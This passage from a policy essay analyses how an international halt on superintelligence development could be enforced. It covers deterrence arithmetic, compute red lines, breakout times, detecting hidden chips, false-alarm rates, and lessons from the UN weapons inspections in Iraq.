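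Suppose a leader values a superintelligence that stays under control at 100 and a catastrophe at −450. If he puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, building the superintelligence is worth 90 minus 45, which is the 45 used for G above. The table shows the results for different estimates of that chance. Its last column gives the minimum probability he must assign to others deciding to attack for the threat to deter him. It assumes that detection and a successful strike each have a 0.9 chance.

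| Chance of catastrophe, in the leader's view | Gain from cheating (G) | Chance of being stopped needed (q) | Chance that others would attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 72.5 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 45 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 15% | 17.5 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 20% | −10 | no threat needed | no threat needed |

A leader who sees no danger in advanced AI has to be almost certain of an attack to be deterred from cheating, while a 50 percent chance is enough to deter one who puts the danger at 15 percent. Persuading leaders that AI is dangerous would therefore do more for a halt than buying more missiles, because it lowers what they hope to gain by cheating and makes other governments' fear easier to understand.

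The usual reply, from Barnett, is that leaders frightened enough to halt AI would also enforce the halt. To be deterred, the target only has to recognize their fear, not share it. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* illustrates this with a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who supplies anarchists with explosives and walks around London with a bomb in his pocket and his hand on the detonator. The police leave him alone because they believe he would set off the bomb, whether or not they agree with him about anything else.

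Governments in a halt could show their fear of AI by what they had given up. If a president has closed his country's most advanced AI projects and let foreign inspectors into its data centers, a rival should take that more seriously than a speech. But it does not prove that he fears AI more than war.

The signal would also be weaker from some members than from others. Scher and colleagues hope to win over governments that care little about losing control of AI but worry about unemployment, misuse or an unstable balance of power. Including them would broaden the halt, but a government that joined to save jobs is unlikely to start a war over a training run. The signal could also weaken over time, because a halt might last for decades and, if it worked, new leaders would not have seen the disasters their predecessors feared.

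Neither Washington nor Beijing yet shows much sign of the necessary fear. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Roussel and colleagues see concern rising, and point to open letters signed by leading researchers and to a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. This suggests that a halt could become popular. It is much weaker evidence that leaders would launch strikes to enforce one, since people can tell a pollster they are worried without having to act on it.

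### Whether to state the threat openly

As a rough rule, Schelling thought, a threat to defend one's own territory is believable even if unspoken, while a threat to fight abroad has to be made believable. He observed that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but some of the French doubted those troops would defend France. The MIRI draft tries to make a threat to strike a foreign data center believable as self-defense by declaring that superintelligence developed anywhere would threaten every party. But Schelling also warned that saying something does not make it true, and that saying it does not always make people believe it even when it is true.

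Schelling thought the surest way to make a threat believable was to give up the chance to back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to fight, and its enemy knows this. In the 1950s Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island close to the Chinese mainland. They could hardly have left under fire, so an attack would have forced them to fight and probably drawn in the United States. Schelling wrote that deterrence usually fails because someone saw an option that the American government had failed to close off to itself.

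Article XII of the MIRI draft obliges no one to strike, so a cheat could reasonably gamble that everyone would hesitate until it was too late. A treaty could reverse the default, for instance by committing named states to strike a confirmed project after a fixed number of days unless the Council voted to stop them. That threat would be much more credible, but it would leave less time to discover a mistake, which is a good reason not to make the response fully automatic. The kill switches that Scher and colleagues mention as an option are more attractive here, because a government would need far less courage to switch off a rival's chips than to bomb them.

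A public threat can bind a government even without such a rule. In 1962, Kennedy warned that a single missile launched from Cuba would bring full retaliation. Schelling thought this threat was disproportionate and hard to reconcile with Kennedy's own policy of measured responses, but he argued that announcing it must have made full retaliation somewhat more likely. A president who ignores his own public threat will look weak, and his rivals know this.

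Yudkowsky has wanted an open threat from the beginning. His TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, asked governments to make their priorities explicit in international diplomacy. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he adds that the great powers must convince each other, and everyone outside the treaty, that their fear of superintelligence outweighs their reluctance to use force. He thinks many wars began because someone failed to see that an act would bring a military response, and he cites Hitler's invasion of Poland and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. A week before Saddam invaded, the American ambassador told him that Washington had no opinion on his border dispute with Kuwait. After the invasion, the United States led a coalition to drive him out.

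The Polish case is more complicated than Yudkowsky makes it. He has Hitler misreading the British warnings on his own, but a reader commenting on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* objects that Hitler relied on his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who was convinced that the British were bluffing and had the London embassy send translations from newspapers that favored appeasement. If so, blunter language might not have helped. Britain was also threatening to fight for another country, which Schelling thought was the hardest kind of threat to make persuasive. A warning about data centers would have to get past advisers who wanted the project to continue, so it would need to reach the leader directly and come with visible preparations for a strike.

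The timing of a threat matters as well as its wording. *Credible Commitments* compares a deterrent threat to a tripwire that a state sets up and then leaves alone, but argues that promises usually work better than threats for getting someone to undo what he has already done. Yudkowsky's imagined message to North Korea, to shut down its data center or lose it, comes after the data center is built. Kim Jong Un would have to give up something he already owned while the whole world watched. The same warning would be easier to obey before construction began, when he could decide not to build and never admit that he had planned to.

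Ambiguity also has advantages. The United States has long avoided saying whether it would fight for Taiwan, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. China has to allow for an American response, but the United States can still decide against one. A vague threat is also less humiliating for the target to obey, and abandoning it does less damage to the country that made it. In 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. When Syria used them on a large scale the following year, he prepared strikes but called them off after Syria agreed to surrender its declared stockpile. Although the threat had achieved something, critics cited the episode for years as proof that American warnings were empty.

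The case for openness is stronger for a halt than for Taiwan. Everyone already knows what an invasion looks like, but few governments would guess that a cluster of 17 H100s or a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could bring an attack unless someone told them. A precise limit lets a state go right up to it, but the MIRI draft sets its limit low enough to allow for that. Those making the threat could announce the limit and their readiness to enforce it without saying how they would do so. A government considering a secret project would then know exactly what was forbidden, but not whether to prepare for hackers, a naval seizure of its chips, or missiles.

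## Detecting a violation in time

A limit deters nobody if other governments cannot tell when a state has crossed it. In the model above, detection was one step with a 90 percent chance of success, but it involves several questions. Suppose Japan again suspects a building in Brazil. Before attacking, Japan would need to know that the building contains AI chips, roughly how many, and whether they are training a new model or running an old one, which the agreement allows. It would also need to estimate how long the training run has left, to know whether it has time to ask questions first. If Brazil has already copied the finished model to other sites, an attack would come too late.

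Satellite photographs might show cooling equipment on the roof, but not what the chips inside are computing. How much Japan has to find out depends on where the agreement draws its red line.

### Red lines for chips and for capabilities

A physical red line limits things that outsiders can count. The main physical red lines in the MIRI draft are the 10²⁴ FLOP limit on training, with monitoring from 10²², and the cap of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, whatever chip supplies it.) The draft also bans further training above 10²³ FLOP on models that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are free to download, so the draft restricts large improvements to them but not their use.

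A capability red line limits what an AI can do. One candidate is fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train their successors without human help. This line is much closer to the danger, because an AI that could do this work might improve very quickly, and rules for human researchers would no longer restrain it.

Capabilities are hard to measure. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities than FLOP, but they write that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it. Testing it afterwards is also unreliable. Barnett points out that standard tests often miss important abilities, and that nobody knows how to measure whether a model could set off dangerous AI development by itself. A foreign government would also need access to the model, which its owner would have strong reasons to refuse.

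Automation also comes gradually. If AI did half of a laboratory's research last year and does four-fifths of it now, governments could argue for months about whether the laboratory had crossed the line. By then the model would exist, and someone might have copied it. The draft's legal definition of superintelligence is even harder to apply, because it covers any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no one could safely test for that ability.

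A physical line avoids these arguments but forbids a lot of harmless activity. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, an open model released in 2025, took about five times the computation that the draft would allow. A government enforcing the line would have to threaten war over training runs that are probably safe, because it cannot tell in advance which ones are dangerous.

The draft does use capability tests to adjust the physical limits. Its technical body can test models trained within the rules, and if they are becoming too capable, the head of that body can lower the limits immediately for 30 days. After that, the Executive Council has to approve the change. This is sensible, but it makes the red line harder to communicate, because a legal cluster could become a violation overnight even if its owner never intended to cheat.

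### How long a breakout would take

Breakout time is the time from a state's decision to violate the halt until nobody can stop it. Other governments have to notice the violation, confirm it, decide what to do and act before then.

The training run is the easiest part to calculate. If a run needs C operations and a state has N chips, each doing s useful operations a second, the run takes

T = C / (N × s).

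At about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 10,000 chips would take the two days mentioned earlier to pass the legal limit. Scher and colleagues get 1.2 days because they assume less precise arithmetic, which the chips can do about twice as fast.

The threat may still be useful even if a cluster can pass the legal limit in two days, because passing the limit is not the same as reaching superintelligence. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the limit, would take the same cluster more than three years, or about four months on a cluster of 100,000 chips. Nobody knows whether even that run would produce superintelligence, and the state would probably need many experiments before it and more training afterwards.

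Suppose other governments take 30 days to notice a training run on 100,000 chips, 20 to check their evidence, 20 to agree on a response and 5 to carry it out. They would finish on day 75 of a run lasting about 116 days, with about 41 days to spare. They would have considerably more time if the violator first had to build the data center, because they could spot the construction.

A state that already has a large monitored data center could expel the inspectors in the morning and begin training the same day. Everyone would know, but the state would start with all its chips in place. Scher and colleagues recognize this weakness. They estimate that a state might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled its chips and chip factories. They chose to keep the chips because existing AI is useful, and they trust monitoring and political will to make up for the shorter warning. Monitoring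 would add little against an open breakout by the United States or China, so their plan would then depend almost entirely on political will.

### How better algorithms shorten the warning

These times assume that training methods stay the same. If better methods cut the computation needed for the same result to a third each year, a run that now needs C would need C / 3ᵗ after t years. After three years, the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 27 times less.

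The table shows how this affects breakout time. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' rough judgment of how easily governments could find a cluster of each size.

| Chips | Time to the legal limit | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for the same result after three years | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 4 months | 4 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 3 years | 6 weeks | Probably fairly easy |
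| 1,000 | 3 weeks | 32 years | 14 months | Unclear |
| 100 | 8 months | 317 years | 12 years | Hard below this size |

After one year of such progress, the four-month run would take only 39 days, so the 75-day response would come too late. After three years, a cluster of 1,000 chips, which governments might never find, could finish in 14 months a run that would once have taken it decades.

The threefold estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues and is also the bottom of the range that Barnett cites. Newer work from 2025 and 2026 extends that range to sixtyfold. At threefold a year, a result that now takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would fit within the legal limit after a little less than six years. That would take less than three years at tenfold and about 18 months at sixtyfold. After three years of sixtyfold progress, the 16 chips that anyone may own privately could do the whole run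 in less than four days, and a halt based on counting chips would no longer work.

That last case is unlikely under a halt that works, since these rates come from an industry in which thousands of researchers compete to train models with less computation. The draft would forbid that research, so progress should slow a lot, though it might not stop. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A jump like that in a secret laboratory could make every other government's estimate of breakout time wrong without their knowing it.

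Detecting forbidden research is harder than detecting a forbidden data center, because a few people with ordinary computers could do some of it. The best way to detect it may be to monitor the people who could do it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Governments could interview them and track where they work. If dozens of them disappeared into unexplained government jobs, that would be suspicious, but it would hardly justify an airstrike.

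Limits on training also don't cover gains made after training. Recent models can give better answers by computing for longer on each one, and Barnett warns that this could make a permitted model dangerous. Governments would then have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them.

### Finding chips that nobody declared

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three jobs: controlling the chips in monitored sites, tracking new chips as factories make them, and finding hidden chips. They work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on dangers to human survival. They expect the first two jobs to remain feasible even if dangerous AI comes to need far fewer chips. Finding hidden chips would fail first, because a small data center looks much like any other building and there are many more buildings of that size to check.

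According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find facilities that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment. Satellites may miss smaller facilities. Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies could realistically check that many sites.

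The list would become less useful as chips improved. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. After three years at that pace, a site drawing 10 megawatts could do the work of about 40,000 H100s instead of 10,000. The MIRI draft bans research on more efficient chips partly for this reason.

Sales records offer another way to search. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organization, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It had located facilities holding only 15 percent of the total, but it was looking for large sites and using public sources. Intelligence agencies could do better. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

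A cluster of 100,000 chips is about half of one percent of the world's supply. If governments accounted for 99 percent of all chips, the missing 1 percent would still be enough for two such clusters. But the missing chips are probably scattered among many owners, and anyone who gathered 100,000 of them in one place would need a power supply that is hard to miss. Barnett worries that new methods will let many small sites train one model together, without gathering the chips.

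People might reveal a project that satellites missed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect a well-hidden site with good security to be hard to detect with satellites and similar methods, but note that a widely scattered project would probably need many accomplices, any of whom could talk. Scher and Thiergart rate human sources, including spies, whistleblowers and interviews, as highly feasible and usable within a year. The MIRI draft would encourage informants by offering them and their families asylum.

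The search for chips would be least complete at the start of the halt. Scher and colleagues plan to have clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest clusters would take two years. During that time, governments would know that some chips were still missing, but not whether the owners were careless or cheating.

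### Learning what known chips are doing

When a state has declared its chips, inspectors can visit them, but they still have to tell permitted work from forbidden training. One fairly simple method relies on the cables between chips, because with current techniques, training a model requires much faster connections than running a finished one. A cluster with slow connections can answer users' questions but cannot do much training. Inspectors could also measure the power a cluster uses, or rerun part of its declared work to see whether the results match.

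Research on more precise methods has grown quickly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes AI verification as a recently emerged research field and deals with recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster when neither side trusts the other's equipment. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) checks declared workloads against the electric current a chip draws. Its data come from an Nvidia H200 and include training hidden inside work declared as something else. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) also looks for physical traces of what a chip is computing.

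Reading one chip on a test bench is much easier than monitoring 100,000 chips owned by a government that is trying to cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts the tools for this by how close they are to use. Those a treaty would need most are still in research and development, including meters on the chip that count its operations, proofs that a training run was what its owner declared, and off-switches in the hardware. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to build chip controls that a competent state could not secretly defeat. In 2025, they knew of no significant progress since that estimate.

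Governments could start a halt before these tools are ready. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner could switch it off and let them confirm that it stayed off. This is reliable but expensive, since businesses would lose the AI services running on the cluster. Better tools would make a halt cheaper to join, but they would do little to help find secret sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focused more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones, which is the harder problem.

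### Arnold's case against relying on observation

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments can watch each other's AI programs well enough to make deterrence safe. His article *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) criticizes MAIM, a proposal for deterrence through sabotage without a treaty. He argues that governments would watch chips and data centers and could miss a decisive advance if it were a new algorithm. A breakthrough could also come too quickly for spies to report it, and the work is spread over many laboratories. Watching them requires espionage, which adds to tension because a spy who can monitor a rival's project can also steal from it.

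Arnold thinks mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, conclude that it was racing for superintelligence, and sabotage it. Or American agencies might fail to notice a powerful new design until China had already won.

His main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that cost much less to build than its American rivals and surprised officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. R1 supports his case against MAIM but is weaker as an argument against a halt. Its training run was well over the MIRI draft's limit, so an inspector could have caught it by its size without predicting how good the model would be. A future DeepSeek model might be harder to catch, because one that needed a tenth as much computation as R1 would be well under the limit.

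A halt would also remove much of the innocent activity that makes intelligence on AI hard to interpret. A party that wanted chips for a cloud service would have to declare them, so an undeclared stockpile would be a violation whatever its purpose. The MIRI draft borrows a rule from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which the parties promise not to obstruct each other's satellites and other remote monitoring or conceal things from that monitoring. None of this helps much with a non-party, which has made no such promises and may have good reasons for secrecy.

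Some of the halt's supporters agree with Arnold on the central point. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that a standoff based on threats of sabotage stays stable only if states can see each other's AI projects clearly. They think visibility is probably high today because frontier training needs so many chips, but that it could decline.

### How many alarms would be real

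Even a very accurate detection method can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose intelligence analysts have a list of 200 suspect sites, two of which are violating the halt. Their method catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags only 2 percent of innocent sites. On average, it will flag 1.8 of the two violators and about four of the 198 innocent sites. If a government bombed every flagged site, about 69 percent of the sites it hit would be innocent.

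This happens because violators are rare. With 99 innocent sites for every guilty one, even a low error rate produces more false alarms than real ones. Doctors face the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease, so they usually follow a positive result with another test before surgery.

A second, independent test of each flagged site helps here too. Suppose it catches 95 percent of real violations and wrongly confirms 5 percent of innocent sites. About 1.71 violators and 0.2 innocent sites remain, so about 90 percent of the confirmed alarms are real.

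This improvement depends on the two tests being independent. If the first test flagged an innocent building because it was hot and used a lot of power, a second test that also relied on heat would probably make the same mistake. If the second test wrongly confirmed half of the innocent sites flagged by the first, only 46 percent of confirmed alarms would be real. Colin Powell's claim in 2003 that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories relied heavily on one defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied. If several agencies repeated one defector's claim, it would seem to come from several sources.

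A longer list of suspects has a similar effect. If better algorithms forced governments to search for smaller sites, the list might grow to 2,000 sites with the same two violators on it. Then only 4 percent of first alarms would be real, and only 46 percent of those confirmed by the second check. These figures assume that both tests work as well as before, but they would probably work worse on smaller sites.

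The more violations the threat deters, the more likely it is that any particular alarm is false. In the most awkward case, where everyone obeys the halt, the first test still wrongly flags four of the 200 sites on average. If analysts repeated the exercise once a year and the errors were unrelated from year to year, one of the innocent sites would fail both tests about once every five years. Over a 30-year halt, about six innocent sites would have apparently solid evidence against them.

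### Striking on intelligence alone

A government might know all this and still decide to attack after one alarm. Suppose it believes that letting a real violation succeed would be ten times as bad as bombing an innocent site. If it had to decide immediately, it should attack whenever the chance of a real violation was above one in eleven, or about 9 percent. An alarm that is 31 percent likely to be real is well above that threshold. A government that expected a successful violation to cause human extinction would accept far weaker evidence, so the leaders who were most worried about AI would also be the most likely to bomb an innocent site.

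If a training run has months to go, the government loses little by spending two weeks on a second check, which cuts the chance of hitting an innocent site from 69 percent to 10 percent. If the run takes only four days, there is no time for the check. By shortening runs, algorithmic progress makes mistaken attacks more likely and real violations harder to stop.

Requiring a second check would let a few more cheats through, because the two tests together catch 85.5 percent of real violations instead of 90 percent. In the example from the previous section where each step had a 0.9 chance of success, the chance of stopping a cheat would fall from 0.73 to 0.69. That is still above the 0.64 needed for deterrence, and states that obeyed the halt would have much less reason to fear an attack. Article XII requires only "credible evidence", which a frightened government could claim to have after one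 alarm. It could instead require two independent kinds of evidence before any attack on a project still months from completion.

Satellite images, power records and intercepted messages can all mislead in related ways, especially if the suspect is trying to deceive. It would be much harder to fool someone who could walk through the building, count the chips and see what they were connected to. Japan might get this firsthand information from a defector, but it would learn more, and sooner, if Brazil let inspectors in.

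## Inspections backed by force

If Brazil opened the building to inspectors, Japan could have its answer within a day or two. The hard case is a government that refuses. A coercive inspection is one that a state accepts because refusing would bring military action. It is a middle course between taking a government at its word and bombing it on suspicion. A state that admits the inspectors is supposed to be safe from attack.

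Threatening force against governments that refuse inspections gives the threat a visible red line. Satellites can't show when a training run passes 10²⁴ FLOP, but a refusal to admit inspectors is easy to see. Admitting inspectors is also easier than complying with an order to shut down a secret project. A guilty government would have to admit that it had such a project, and an innocent one would have nothing to shut down, but both can let inspectors in. A guilty government might even abandon its project before the inspection and claim it had never existed. The halt would lose little as long as no finished model had been taken out of the facility.

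Refusals would also be useful evidence. In the earlier example of 200 suspect sites, the first test flagged 1.8 violators and about four innocent sites on average. If every violator but only one in 20 innocent owners turned inspectors away, about 90 percent of refusals would come from violators. If half of the innocent owners refused, perhaps to protect military secrets, the figure would fall to 48 percent. A threat of force should persuade more innocent owners to open up, but only if they believe that doing so will keep them safe, a belief that was tested in Iraq for 12 years.

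### What the inspectors achieved in Iraq

In early 1991 a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait. On April 3 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would inspect the nuclear program, and a new Special Commission, UNSCOM, would inspect the rest. The resolution gave Iraq 15 days to declare what it had. According to the United Nations' *UNSCOM*, a chronology of the inspections, Iraq declared some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles, and claimed to have no biological weapons program.

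In June inspectors tried to intercept vehicles carrying calutrons, machines for enriching uranium, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep them away. Iraq later had to give up the machines, and international supervisors oversaw their destruction. In September inspectors found documents about Iraq's efforts to build a nuclear weapon. When the team refused to hand them over, Iraq kept it in a parking lot for four days. According to the United Nations, Iraq let the team leave with the documents after the president of the Security Council threatened enforcement.

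Iraq often yielded to threats in these early years, and once to bombing. In January 1993 it stopped UNSCOM from flying its own aircraft into the country. After France, Britain and the United States bombed sites in southern Iraq, Iraq told UNSCOM it could resume flights. That summer Iraq blocked cameras at two missile test stands, then gave way after the Council warned it. In November it accepted long-term monitoring, which it had called unlawful two years earlier. By June 1994 UNSCOM had destroyed large quantities of chemical agents, their ingredients and the equipment for making them.

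Even if a threat of force gets inspectors into a site, they may arrive too late to find what they came for. In July 1992 Iraq kept inspectors out of its Ministry of Agriculture for about three weeks. According to the United Nations, the evidence once they got in suggested that someone had removed material while they waited. In March 1996 Iraqi officials delayed teams at five sites for up to 17 hours. In September 1997 inspectors outside another site filmed people burning documents and emptying cans of ash into a river.

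Force also did little to help inspectors work out where to look. They had been in Iraq for four years before their own detective work led it to admit, in July 1995, that it had run an offensive biological weapons program. The next month Hussein Kamel, who had been in charge of all Iraq's weapons programs, left for Jordan. Iraq, apparently fearing what he would reveal, handed over a large collection of documents that it said he had hidden on a chicken farm. The United Nations says these led to further disclosures about the nerve agent VX and the attempt to build a nuclear weapon. Much of what a secret AI project would have to hide, such as code and training methods, is more like those documents than like a chemical plant.

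### How inspections ended in 1998

Resolution 687 combined its threat with a reward: the embargo on Iraqi oil would end once the Security Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. Iraq threatened to stop cooperating over the embargo in 1994 and again in 1995. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. Iraq had often cheated, but her statement weakened its main reason to start complying.

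In October 1997 Iraq said it would no longer deal with UNSCOM's American staff, and two weeks later it ordered them to leave. Russia negotiated their return, but Iraq then declared eight presidential sites off limits. In February 1998, with American forces preparing to strike, Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated a deal in Baghdad. Iraq promised unrestricted access. In return, the United Nations repeated its members' commitment to Iraq's sovereignty and territorial integrity, and agreed to special procedures for the presidential sites. Inspectors had entered all eight by April 4.

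This was probably the best example of a threat and an assurance working together, and it lasted less than six months. In August, Iraq's deputy prime minister demanded that UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, certify that Iraq had disarmed. Butler said he could not. Two days later, according to the United Nations, Iraq stopped cooperating and said it would not resume until the Security Council lifted the oil embargo and reorganized UNSCOM. Iraq ended the remaining monitoring on October 31. The Council unanimously condemned this as a flagrant violation, according to a United Nations press release (1998).

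On November 14 Iraq backed down just in time to avoid an American and British attack. The Acronym Institute reported that the two governments warned they would strike without notice if Iraq broke its word again. A month later the IAEA told the Security Council that it had received enough cooperation to do its work. Butler told the Council that UNSCOM had not received enough, and said Iraq had withheld documents and blocked inspections. The United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox the next day, while the Council was meeting to discuss the two reports.

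Arms Control Today's *UNSCOM Future Uncertain After Strikes on Iraq* reports that the attack used 415 cruise missiles and 650 aircraft sorties against more than 100 targets and damaged 85 percent of them. Suspected chemical and biological production plants were not targeted. Defense Secretary William Cohen explained that some had civilian activities on other floors. He also said the strikes were not meant to destabilize the regime, but President Clinton said when announcing them that a new Iraqi government would be the best way to end the threat.

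The timing of the attack did further harm. On December 13, two days before Butler delivered his report, Washington and London had ordered the attack, expecting the report to be negative, which it was. News reports soon accused Butler of collaborating with American plans, which he denied. A government deciding whether to admit inspectors would want to know that their findings could still affect whether it was attacked.

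The inspectors left before the bombing, and Iraq did not let them return for nearly four years. The Security Council split over the strikes, which Russia and China called illegal. In December 1999 the Council created a new inspection body, UNMOVIC, but France, Russia and China abstained, as the Washington Institute notes, and Iraq rejected it. The strikes probably damaged some weapons facilities, but they also ended the inspections, which had been the best source of information about the others.

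### The Carnegie plan for coercive inspections

By 2002 the Bush administration was threatening to invade Iraq. The Carnegie Endowment's *Iraq* (2002), a collection of papers by former inspectors, officers and regional experts, proposed inspections backed by force instead. Jessica Mathews, the endowment's president, wrote the main proposal. She thought that Saddam Hussein would never willingly stop pursuing forbidden weapons, but that he cared most about staying in power and would give them up if he were convinced that he would otherwise be destroyed.

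The plan would have given UNMOVIC and the IAEA a multinational army. Charles Boyd, a retired American air force general, sketched an armored cavalry regiment on the Jordanian border, one or two air-mobile brigades in eastern Turkey, and at least two more brigades in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. These troops would need two to three times the air power already patrolling Iraq's no-fly zones. During an inspection, the army could ban all Iraqi military movement over as much as two-thirds of the country for up to 24 hours, and attack any force that disobeyed.

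Inspectors would be able to enter any site at any time without warning. UNMOVIC's chairman would choose the sites without asking the Security Council and decide whether soldiers should accompany the inspectors. If a site looked too dangerous to enter, he could withdraw his team and call for air strikes to destroy the site. Boyd expected the disarmament phase to take less than two years, but Mathews opposed any fixed deadline because Iraq could stall until it passed.

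In exchange, the United States would promise not to invade while inspections were working. Mathews called this the critical element. If Iraq did not believe the promise, she wrote, it would have no reason to comply and would want to keep any weapons it had for its own defense. She still thought Washington could keep saying that it favored regime change, as it had with Cuba for 40 years. The comparison is less reassuring because the United States also planned to put several brigades on Iraq's borders.

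Boyd saw part of this problem. His force had to intimidate Iraq and be able to grow quickly into an invasion, yet be small and international enough not to look like an invasion force waiting for an excuse. Strengthening the threat would have weakened the assurance. There were also reasons for such a large force. Patrick Clawson, another contributor, argued that Saddam had learned to live with limited air strikes because he expected them to be brief and leave his regime intact.

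Clawson's other objections concerned Iraq's neighbors. An American army based in the Gulf for years could strain relations with its hosts and strengthen their Islamist opponents. Iran would have to worry that the same army might attack it next. Saddam might also doubt that Turkey and the Arab monarchies would allow an attack from their territory, in which case the threat would fail. Clawson did not claim to know how to press Saddam without endangering the Gulf's stability.

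Shibley Telhami, who studied Arab politics, doubted that anyone in the region would believe the assurance. He thought most people there would see inspections as a step toward justifying a war, and some believed that uncertainty about Iraq's weapons was helping to keep the Americans out. He recommended a firm promise not to go to war if inspections succeeded, along with rewards such as a complete end to economic sanctions. He recognized that this meant putting disarmament ahead of removing Saddam, a choice Washington had never clearly made.

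### Inspectors return, and the invasion follows

The threat of invasion brought the inspectors back to Iraq. According to Carnegie's collection, Iraq had flatly rejected UNMOVIC a year earlier but reopened talks with Annan as American threats grew. On September 16, 2002, Iraq's foreign minister accepted inspectors "without conditions". The White House responded by listing the times Iraq had made similar promises and then imposed conditions.

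In November the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1441, which offered Iraq a final opportunity to comply. Cirincione, Mathews and colleagues wrote in a follow-up report that the resolution and American policy embodied the core of their approach. Inspections resumed on November 27. According to a Carnegie Endowment summary (2003), Rolf Ekeus, who had led UNSCOM until 1997, said in February that Iraq had not yet seriously obstructed the inspections. He thought the inspections of the 1990s had been fundamentally successful and that conditions were now better.

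By mid-March UNMOVIC had carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites and found no stockpiles of forbidden weapons. It did find that the Al Samoud 2 missile could fly farther than the permitted 150 kilometers, and Iraq destroyed about 70 of them under supervision. UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007) lists the missile as operational in 2003. The IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's chairman, said he needed months to finish the work.

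The inspectors did not get more time. More than 200,000 American and British troops were waiting in the region, and keeping them there through the summer would have been expensive and hard on the troops. The threat of force that had got inspectors into Iraq now limited how long they could stay, which Mathews had warned against. On March 17 President Bush gave Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq, a demand that cooperation with inspectors could not satisfy. The inspectors left the next day, and the invasion began on March 20.

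The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear program in 1991. It also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, and that he wanted Iran to think he might still have some. The Bush administration was therefore right that Saddam wanted these weapons but wrong that he still had them, and the inspectors had been far more successful than most governments believed.

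Iraq had made it hard to prove that it no longer had banned weapons. In March 1992 it admitted that it had secretly destroyed most of its undeclared missiles and chemical weapons the previous summer, although Resolution 687 required international supervision. For the next decade, inspectors could not tell whether missing weapons had been destroyed or hidden. Article V of the MIRI draft has a good rule for avoiding this problem. Parties may not destroy AI chips without oversight, and even a broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

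### Why a threat needs an assurance

Iraq let inspectors into sites because it feared what would happen if it refused, and the largest threat, in 2002, produced the best access. But that threat came from a US government that seemed intent on removing Saddam Hussein anyway, and a state that expects an attack whatever it does has little to gain by admitting inspectors.

The logic is easy to write down. Let b be the chance of attack if a state refuses inspectors, and a the chance of attack if it admits them. Let L be the loss from an attack and k the cost of the inspection itself, including exposed secrets and humiliation. The state should admit the inspectors when

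(b − a) × L > k.

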